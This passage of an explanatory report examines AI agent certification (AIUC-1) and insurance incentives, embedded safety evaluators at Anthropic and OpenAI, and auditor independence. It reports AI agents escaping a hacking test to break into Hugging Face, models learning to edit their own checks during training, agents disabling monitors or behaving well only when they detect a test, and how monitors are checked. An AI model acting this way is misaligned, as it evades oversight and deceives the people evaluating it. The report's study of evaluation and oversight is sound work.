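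AIUC describes at least five of the standard's requirements as optional, including monitoring the agent for risks, flagging its riskiest outputs for human review and letting users interrupt it. A buyer could easily assume that every certified agent has these safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, includes monitoring and human review in its summary of the safety area without mentioning that they are optional. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the first seven requirements on data and privacy are all mandatory, and myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists that test as mandatory for agents that produce text or speech.

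Most requirements list supplementary controls as well as expected ones. For an agent that gives refunds, the expected controls include limits on the size of its transactions, like the £50 limit that would protect the bank's agent from an attacker. They also include tracking the agent's use of tools, but recording the full chain of steps it took is supplementary, as is human approval for sensitive actions. Singapore's testing kit for agents puts more weight on the full chain of steps.

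The standard sets no maximum failure rate for the outside tests. It requires, for example, that a qualified outsider test for hallucinations every quarter and that the vendor document the results and any fixes. AIUC may apply its own pass marks when it issues certificates, but a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the agent invented facts in 0.1% of tests or 5%.

The expected evidence for the two society requirements is mainly the results of the model developer's own tests for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. This is reasonable, because a company that rents a model can hardly repeat a frontier lab's research on weapons, but the certificate adds little independent evidence on those risks.

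The vendor chooses an AIUC-accredited audit firm. Schellman (2026), a large compliance auditor, became the first accredited firm in February 2026. BSI, the British certifier, also carries out these audits. They cover governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews all the evidence and issues the certificate, which lasts 12 months.

National bodies such as UKAS accredit the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage AI. AIUC instead accredits its own auditors, so nobody outside the scheme vouches for them. That may be changing. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA, the main American accountants' body, joined with AIUC in October to offer a certification of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA also governs SOC 2, a widely used report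 on a company's general security controls, so its involvement should help AIUC win over corporate buyers.

### How ElevenLabs got a certificate and a policy

ElevenLabs makes AI voices and a platform on which other businesses build agents that answer calls, make sales or book appointments. In February 2026 it became the first company with an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for voice agents, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026).

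Certification starts with scoping, when the vendor and its assessors agree which agent the certificate will cover. The auditor then collects evidence, such as proof that a voice agent tells callers at the start that they are talking to an AI. AIUC tests the agent, and the process ends with an audit report. Fin sells a customer service agent, and its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* estimates that the process takes four to ten weeks. Much of the ElevenLabs assessment probably took place before any outside auditor had full approval, because Schellman became the first authorised auditor only eight days before the ElevenLabs announcement.

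AIUC put ElevenLabs through more than 5,000 simulations based on documented AI failures, from hallucinations to prompt injection. According to TecnoAndroid, AI runs and analyses such tests, and people make the final check. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out that the total includes many versions of the same attack, such as one hostile instruction in several languages, so the number overstates the range of the tests. Mindgard sells its own security tests to companies that want an AIUC-1 certificate, but the point is sound, because a tester learns more from 500 scenarios that fit an agent's tools and permissions than from 5,000 that don't.

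Insurers used the results to offer ElevenLabs a policy that covers mistakes such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information. AIUC claims that the testing "proved the robustness" of the product and presents the insurers' willingness to cover it as a sign of confidence. But neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs appears to have published the failure rates or the policy's price, maximum payout or exclusions. An insurer will cover even a fairly unreliable agent if the premium is high enough or the maximum payout low enough, so a policy is little evidence of safety unless its terms are known.

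The certificate also can't cover every way customers use the platform. Businesses have deployed over three million voice agents on it, and each business gives its agents their own instructions, data and tools. AIUC itself argued, in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured. A bank that builds an agent on ElevenLabs still has to test whether that agent quotes the right fees.

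Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define an AI agent, so vendors can choose what they submit under that name. A vendor with a cautious agent that answers questions and a riskier one that changes customers' orders could certify only the first and advertise the certificate on its home page. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

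Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accounting and audit firms, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in May 2026, after an audit by Schellman. It also sells a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits (Fieldguide, 2026), so AIUC has certified a company that can help the AIUC-1 scheme grow. Dattani said in the announcement that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later, AIUC more accurately told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

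How many other agents have certificates is less clear. Mindgard names Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the early companies to sign up, but it also describes both as contributors to the standard, and they may have contributed without having an agent certified.

### What a test is worth to an insurer

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected cost is $20,000 a year, and an insurer has to charge at least that much before adding expenses and profit. If passing a test shows that the chance is only 1%, the expected cost falls to $10,000. The insurer can then cut the premium by up to $10,000, so a vendor that only wants cheaper insurance should pay no more than that for the test.

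AIUC-1 has no list price, according to Mindgard, but an audit and a year of quarterly tests could easily cost more than $10,000. If the possible loss is $10 million, the same test would justify an insurance discount of up to $100,000. Discounts are therefore most likely to cover the cost of testing when a company has a lot to insure. A smaller vendor will probably get certified only if its customers ask for it, which Zeltser considers the clearest reason to do so.

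An insurer also wants the test to be accurate. For example, 100 vendors might apply for cover, 80 with agents that have a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss and 20 with agents that have a 6% chance. If the test rejects all 20 risky agents, the insurer can charge the other 80 vendors $10,000 each and expect to break even before expenses. If a lenient test passes ten of the risky agents, the insurer collects $900,000 from 90 vendors but should expect to pay out $1.4 million. A certifier paid only by its clients would do better with the lenient test, because it would issue 90 certificates instead of 80.

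Rejecting risky agents doesn't prevent any losses if their owners keep using them without insurance. Charging more to insure them gives the owners a reason to fix them. At these rates, a vendor with a 6% agent would pay $60,000 a year for cover and would save $50,000 a year by cutting the risk to 1%. That is a much stronger incentive than the $10,000 discount from the average price, but it only works if the insurer can tell risky agents from safer ones.

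### How much AIUC has at stake

All this assumes that whoever runs the test also pays for the losses, but AIUC is not a licensed insurer, according to Mindgard, which cites media reports. AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and signs up customers on behalf of a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. Beazley, a large specialist insurer, is reportedly among its partners. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums, possibly with a bonus if claims are low.

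In the example above, with a 20% commission and no bonus, AIUC would earn $160,000 using the accurate test and $180,000 using the lenient one. AIUC would gain $20,000 by passing the ten risky agents, plus any fees for testing and certifying them, while the insurer should expect to lose $500,000.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their company directly. A bonus for low claims would give AIUC a financial stake in how certified agents perform, and an insurer that kept losing money would eventually end the partnership, which could put a young company out of business. But the insurer might take years to notice that the test was too easy, and AIUC would earn commissions in the meantime. The founders' argument would be much stronger if AIUC published how it shares losses with its partners.

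Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC has more reason to be careful than the agencies did if its income depends on insurance claims, but it also controls more of the process. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zack Korman, a security researcher whom both Zeltser and Mindgard cite, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step.

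Auditors have little reason to make up for any leniency by AIUC. They depend on vendors for repeat business, and finding fault with AIUC's own tests would mean criticising the company whose accreditation they need to stay in the market.

Mindgard found no public rule on how long a vendor has to repair a certified agent that fails one of its quarterly tests, or on when the agent loses its certificate. If AIUC withdrew the certificate, it would lose a client and perhaps an insurance customer too. A fixed deadline for repairs and a public list of lapsed certificates would make it harder for AIUC to overlook a failure. AIUC could also publish the share of applicants that fail and the number of claims against certified agents, which would give buyers their first real evidence of how strict the scheme is.

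AIUC has been open about its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that outside certificates should never replace a bank's own judgement, and that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's library of attacks lacks a new kind of prompt injection, every certified agent could have the same weakness, and every insurance policy that depends on the certificate could be exposed to it.

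### What claims can miss

Even an insurer that bears all the losses may have trouble finding out whether a test works, because serious losses are rare. In the example, the insurer's chance of receiving no claims in its first year is about 45% with the accurate test and about 24% with the lenient one, so it would learn very little from a year without claims. By the time it had enough claims to see the difference, vendors would probably have replaced the models in most of their agents, and the old claims would not be good evidence of the new risks.

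Until they have more claims data, insurers are using test results and other evidence of good management. AIUC says its simulations give insurers the risk profile they need to set a price. But to estimate expected losses from test results, an insurer also has to know how often the simulated situations arise in real use and how much each failure costs. If an agent mishandles 1% of hostile calls, the yearly loss could be negligible if it gets ten such calls a year and very large if it gets 100,000. The tests are better at showing which of two similar agents is riskier than at estimating the losses from either.

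Many customers may also have losses at once, which could bankrupt an insurer even if it prices each policy correctly. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it should expect about $1 million in claims a year, and the chance of more than five claims is less than 0.1%. If all 100 agents run on one model and a single fault in it would cause all the losses together, the average is still $1 million a year, but there is a 1% chance each year of $100 million in claims.

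AIUC recognises this danger and has recommended that financial authorities track how many institutions depend on the same model or agent platform. An insurer can do the same with its own customers, then limit how many it covers that rely on the same model or cap its total payout for a single event. These measures protect the insurer but leave customers without full cover when they all need it at once.

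Policy limits also weaken the insurer's incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 million, and the insured agent has a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking records and causing $50 million in damage. The expected cost of the leak is $50,000 a year, but the insurer's share is only $1,000, so the insurer has no financial reason to spend $10,000 a year testing for it. The deployer would bear the other $49 million and so has good reason to pay for the test, unless a loss of that size would bankrupt it.

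Some of the harm AI agents cause costs insurers nothing. A liability policy pays when someone has a legal claim against the policyholder, so the insurer pays nothing if a job applicant never finds out that a faulty agent rejected their application, or if the law does not hold the company responsible for the harm. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance will mainly deal with legal liability and does not suit every kind of AI risk. A public body worried about unfair treatment or large-scale misuse would therefore be unwise to let insurers choose the tests.

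### Armilla and the move to explicit cover

Armilla insures both companies that use AI and companies that sell it. In *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, Dawson and Wahl (2026), who both work for Armilla, favour setting the terms of cover using a wider range of evidence than one certificate, drawn from assurance, evaluation and a company's governance. They argue that this would give companies a financial incentive to make AI safer, because those that manage their AI well would get better terms.

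An insurer that accepts many kinds of evidence is less likely to miss a risk because of one testing company's blind spots. A vendor might offer a report from Resaro or the results of an attack by Gray Swan. But two testers can report very different attack success rates for the same system, so the insurer would need considerable expertise to compare applicants' reports. AIUC avoids much of that difficulty by testing everyone against its own standard. An insurer might do best to require one common set of tests and then pay a different firm to retest a sample of the agents that pass.

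Armilla's two products also give it different reasons for testing. Liability cover pays when someone claims compensation from the company using the AI. A performance warranty pays when a product does not do what its vendor promised, even if nobody sues. If a vendor promised that its software would read 95% of invoices correctly and it read only 91% correctly, the customer could claim under the warranty. The insurer has to measure accuracy before covering such a promise, and the customer has to measure it again to make a claim. To avoid disputes over the test, they need to agree in advance on which invoices count.

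Demand for either product depends partly on what ordinary business insurance covers. Most policies still don't mention AI, so a bank whose chatbot gives bad advice may not know whether its policy will pay until it makes a claim. Wahl reports that insurers are adding wording that either excludes AI or expressly includes it, and expects this to speed up the growth of separate AI cover. Armilla sells that cover and would benefit, but the reasoning is sensible. A bank whose renewed policy excludes AI losses has to go without cover, stop using the chatbot or look for a specialist insurer, which will probably ask how the bank has tested the chatbot.

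Exclusions could also have the opposite effect, because if specialist cover is expensive, a company may carry the risk itself and skip the test. This is more likely if the company has never had a serious AI failure, which is probably true of most companies.

Partnership on AI's report on demand for assurance concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for getting companies to buy it. Insurers are waiting for reliable tests, but testing firms would find it easier to pay for better tests if insurers were already offering discounts. The organisation expects the two markets to help each other grow over time, and thinks insurers and policymakers can speed this up.

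According to Wahl, it recommends that insurers share what they learn from their own risk assessments. That would help testers find out which test results predict losses. But an insurer with good claims data can set better prices than its competitors, so it has a strong commercial reason to keep the data to itself. Regulators could address this problem by collecting claims data from all insurers and publishing only the totals for each kind of agent and failure.

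## Accenture's evaluators inside Anthropic

Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, helps businesses and governments use AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would also work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to a developer's systems and staff. Accenture, which mostly serves organizations that deploy AI, was entering the small field of frontier AI evaluation, and Anthropic would pay for its work.

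### The terms

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators six days earlier, in an essay that called on AI companies to slow down. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intended.

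Anthropic promised Faculty's evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They should be able to watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to staff. They can then check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no agreed way to fund them. It will pay for Accenture's work directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, but it isn't clear how much of that will pay for work at Anthropic. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture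 may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators.

The announcement did not specify who decides what Faculty may publish. Anthropic partly answered this in October by describing three tiers of evaluator. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the third also get employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR, a non-profit, was in the third tier and that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. This suggests that Faculty had not yet received the access Anthropic had announced a month before. Faculty does not appear to have published any findings so far.

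### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture was already a large customer and sales partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use the models, and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Accenture's deployment of the tool as the largest.

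The partnership runs for three years, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*, so it will overlap with the evaluation work until late 2028. The companies have not disclosed its value.

Accenture therefore has its own reasons to want Claude to look safe. If Faculty found a serious fault in a model, Accenture's consultants might have to explain it to the banks and ministries where they had just installed that model, which would be awkward even if Anthropic took the criticism well. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the companies' press releases did not mention this conflict of interest. Accenture referred NPR to those press releases, and Anthropic did not reply.

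Accenture also sells OpenAI's technology. Briefly's *Accenture struck a deal with Anthropic* notes that Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic. Working with OpenAI makes Accenture less reliant on Anthropic, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about what Faculty's staff see.

### What frontier evaluators examine

When Resaro tested a German ministry's chatbot, it could learn most of what it needed by asking the chatbot questions and checking the answers. It did not need to know how the developer had trained the underlying model. Frontier evaluators test the model itself, often before anyone outside the lab has used it. They usually want to know about its dangerous capabilities, hidden aims and safeguards, and what happened in training.

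Tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much a model could help with, for example, hacking or making a biological weapon. Evaluators give the model difficult tasks in the field and score the results. They learn little from a refusal, because someone may later find a way round it, so they ideally test a version of the model that does not refuse. They also need time to find the instructions and tools with which the model performs best. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, NPR reports.

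Hidden aims are harder to test for. An evaluator might give an agent a chance to switch off the software that monitors it, then see whether the agent does so. But the agent may behave well only because it recognises the test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that labs are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe they are not being watched. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, is more optimistic about current models, and told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that they do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

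Training records can help an evaluator find problems that tests miss. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results, and the model learns to do whatever earns the reward. Suppose a developer rewards a programming model whenever its code passes a set of checks, and the model discovers that it can edit the checks. The finished model might never do this in front of an evaluator, but the evaluator could see from the training records how often it cheated and whether the developer's software rewarded it. If the developer has kept checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, the evaluator can also find out when the cheating began.

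Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests from the public and monitors that watch the lab's own agents. Evaluators depend on the monitors because serious misbehaviour is rare. If a lab's agents ran a million sessions and misbehaved badly in ten, an evaluator who read 3,000 sessions at random would have about a 3% chance of seeing any of the ten. The evaluator will learn more by starting with the sessions that the monitor flagged and by checking how much the monitor misses. For example, the evaluator can give the monitor 100 examples of known misbehaviour and count how many it catches. A good result is evidence only about the kinds of misbehaviour that the evaluator thought to include.

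All this requires access to unreleased models, training data and internal logs, as well as conversations with staff who can interpret the logs. An application tester also needs confidential material, such as the bank's instructions and documents, but only about one product. A frontier evaluator needs some of a lab's most valuable secrets. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks.

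Faculty has some relevant experience from helping the UK government's AI Security Institute test models. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge should help Faculty design realistic tests, but it is much less useful for judging whether a training run rewarded deception.

### METR's unpaid work

An evaluator can investigate an AI company without charging it a fee. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, and METR took no payment from OpenAI. The team had two days at OpenAI's offices and later got four more, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse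 it, and they acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

Donors pay for METR's work. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in roughly six months, up from contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

METR still depends on the labs for access. It has disclosed that working with unreleased models and getting free computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a research centre with some lab employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the labs. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Experts with no such links would be hard to find in a field of a few dozen organisations.

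METR has nonetheless published findings that Anthropic can't have wanted. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. This was a criticism of the argument, not a finding that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

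Since October, six METR employees have had desks, computers and internal access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

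Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been until a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR used its right to criticise the redactions to warn readers that they couldn't check much of the basis for this important and unwelcome conclusion.

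### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and separately assess its monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

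Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although it will publish some of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same point and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. OpenAI had already bought Promptfoo, and an evaluator that hopes to be bought has a reason to please the likely buyer, even if it charges no fee.

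Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during OpenAI's own use of the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it.

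The table compares the published terms of four arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Announced as comparable to an employee's, apparently more limited so far | Not settled when announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the in-house risk teams | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
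| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know something was missing but not what, as with METR's redactions.

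Critics concluded that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work, that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

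By early December, Apollo was complaining too. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole evaluation as covering only part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the access assessors initially had. Chen said they had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

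The scope matters because a model goes through several stages of training. If Apollo sees only one, it can't rule out that another stage encouraged subversion. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

### The dismissed employees

Access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, while it was negotiating with evaluators. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with them.

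Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Talking to them was therefore part of the job, but no public evidence settles whether Korbak shared more than OpenAI allowed.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared searches of their phones. If so, the dismissals may discourage people from talking to evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds. Private interviews would help, and METR proposed in October that every developer allow them. A written list of what staff may discuss with an evaluator would also help, because employees could check it before speaking.

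### What an evaluator can afford to lose

Losing one lab as a client could badly hurt Vals, or any other specialist that depends on frontier labs' fees. A firm with three equal-sized clients would lose a third of its income if one left, while a firm with 300 would lose a third of 1%. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

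Accenture could lose the Anthropic contract with little effect on its finances, which is an advantage over a small testing firm. Its sales are about $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic paid it $1 billion over five years, the work would bring in less than 0.3% of its revenue.

But Accenture may have more to lose than the evaluation contract. Suppose it earns $20 million a year in profit from evaluating Anthropic and $200 million from its other work with Claude. If a harsh report had a 5% chance of ending only the evaluation work, the expected loss would be $1 million a year, compared with $11 million if it had the same chance of ending both. Accenture could afford either loss, but the managers who run the Claude business could lose most of their work, so they have good reason to make their views known inside the firm.

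Anthropic would also hurt itself by punishing Accenture, because it would lose a very large customer and a partner that brings its models to other businesses. Accenture may therefore be better able to resist pressure than an evaluator that needs Anthropic more than Anthropic needs it. The greater danger may be that both companies prefer not to upset a profitable arrangement.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients, and no single one could have bankrupted it by leaving. In 2000, it earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling Enron other services. It approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came out. Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it had separated before Enron failed. American law now bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit.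 Having many clients evidently does not guarantee independence from a lucrative one. Andersen's collapse also gives large firms a strong reason to be careful, provided someone will eventually find out what they missed.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on independence. They wanted embedded evaluators to have no owners or governors from the frontier labs, no other significant business with the labs and no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture fails the second condition on any ordinary reading. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could plausibly meet that standard. The researchers' condition on other business is the better one here, since a firm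 can have a strong interest in a client's success without depending on that client.

Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing the contract's rules on scope, publication and early termination. Accenture could keep Faculty's evaluators apart from the staff who sell Claude, and make sure the evaluators' pay and promotion don't depend on those sales. These steps would be quick, though not as good as separating the businesses.

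### The experiment in Gujarat

Most evidence about auditors' incentives comes from scandals, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to improve them. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as employers do under New York's bias-audit law.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

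- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

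The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Once factories could no longer get false readings, they apparently found it cheaper to clean up than to risk a penalty.

The experiment's main lesson is that an honest evaluator is easier to find when the company under examination can't choose, pay or dismiss it, and this probably applies to AI. The factories got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, or prove that a central fund alone would make Faculty's reports more reliable if Anthropic still chose the evaluator.

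Random assignment would be harder to arrange for frontier labs. Gujarat had many auditors who could do much the same job, whereas few organisations can examine a frontier model's training, and each may need months to learn how a lab works. But even with only three labs and three qualified evaluators, assignment would remove the incentive to please, because a lab couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with its next contract. Evaluators could rotate every two years, say, to give them time to learn how each lab works.

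Repeat checks would be harder still, because two teams looking for hidden aims may use different methods and disagree for good reasons, whereas two technicians measuring the same chimney should get about the same number. The model may also have changed between checks. One possible substitute is to plant known examples of misbehaviour in the records and see how many an evaluator finds. Another is to have a second team reread a sample of the same transcripts and count the serious cases the first team missed. Either would catch careless work, but not a lab that withheld the relevant records from everyone.

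Gujarat's regulator could also punish or even close factories based on a bad report. Faculty and METR can only publicize their findings, and the lab decides whether to act. The underlying problem may also be different. There is no evidence that frontier evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, and METR's record suggests that it does not. Evaluators complain mostly about having too little time and access, and paying them from another source would not by itself give them more of either.

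### Proposals for levels and payment

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers, proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit can provide. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which advocates such audits.

Level 1 is roughly best practice at the time of publication, with limited testing over a fixed period and restricted access. At levels 2 and 3, auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the organisation as well as its models. Level 4 involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes level 4 as strong enough to support a treaty between countries.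 Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced.

The scale would make announcements such as Anthropic's easier to compare. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond limited testing and probably approaches level 2. Apollo's access to selected records over four months is harder to place on the scale until both sides agree on what it includes. Placing Faculty's work requires knowing what its staff can see.

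The paper favours disclosing financial ties and finding alternatives to auditors who depend financially on the companies they examine. The obvious alternative is a pooled fund, an idea Anthropic supports. Anthropic's $1 billion, spread over five years, would give such a fund $200 million a year, nearly 15 times what METR received in 2024. But the fund would need a board the labs don't control and contributions they can't stop after a bad report. Government money would avoid the labs' influence, though officials might be lenient with a company they favour or harsh with one they dislike.

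Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. American banks also help pay for their examiners, through fees to the regulator. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, which matters at least as much as who funds them.

Customers and insurers could also pay for audits. Brundage expects large businesses to demand them before relying on a model, and insurers to require them before offering cover. AVERI takes money from some employees of leading AI companies and from AIUC, which shows how few funders in this field have no ties to it.

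On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments. Each promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they have until 31 December to hire one. The US government has not set a method for the evaluations, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before knowing all the standards that might apply.

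The deadline may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have evaluators in their offices. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. The other signatories might comply most quickly by hiring a large firm that already works for them, roughly as Anthropic did with Accenture. California's new laws on AI auditors are a first attempt to set rules for who may do this work.

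## California's laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires some auditors to register with the state and sets rules on their independence. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary status for auditors that the state considers expert, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law requires anyone to buy an audit. By contrast, New York City requires employers to buy audits of their hiring software but sets few rules for auditors. A legal guide on Mondaq describes California as the first American state to regulate who may audit AI.

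### Who has to register

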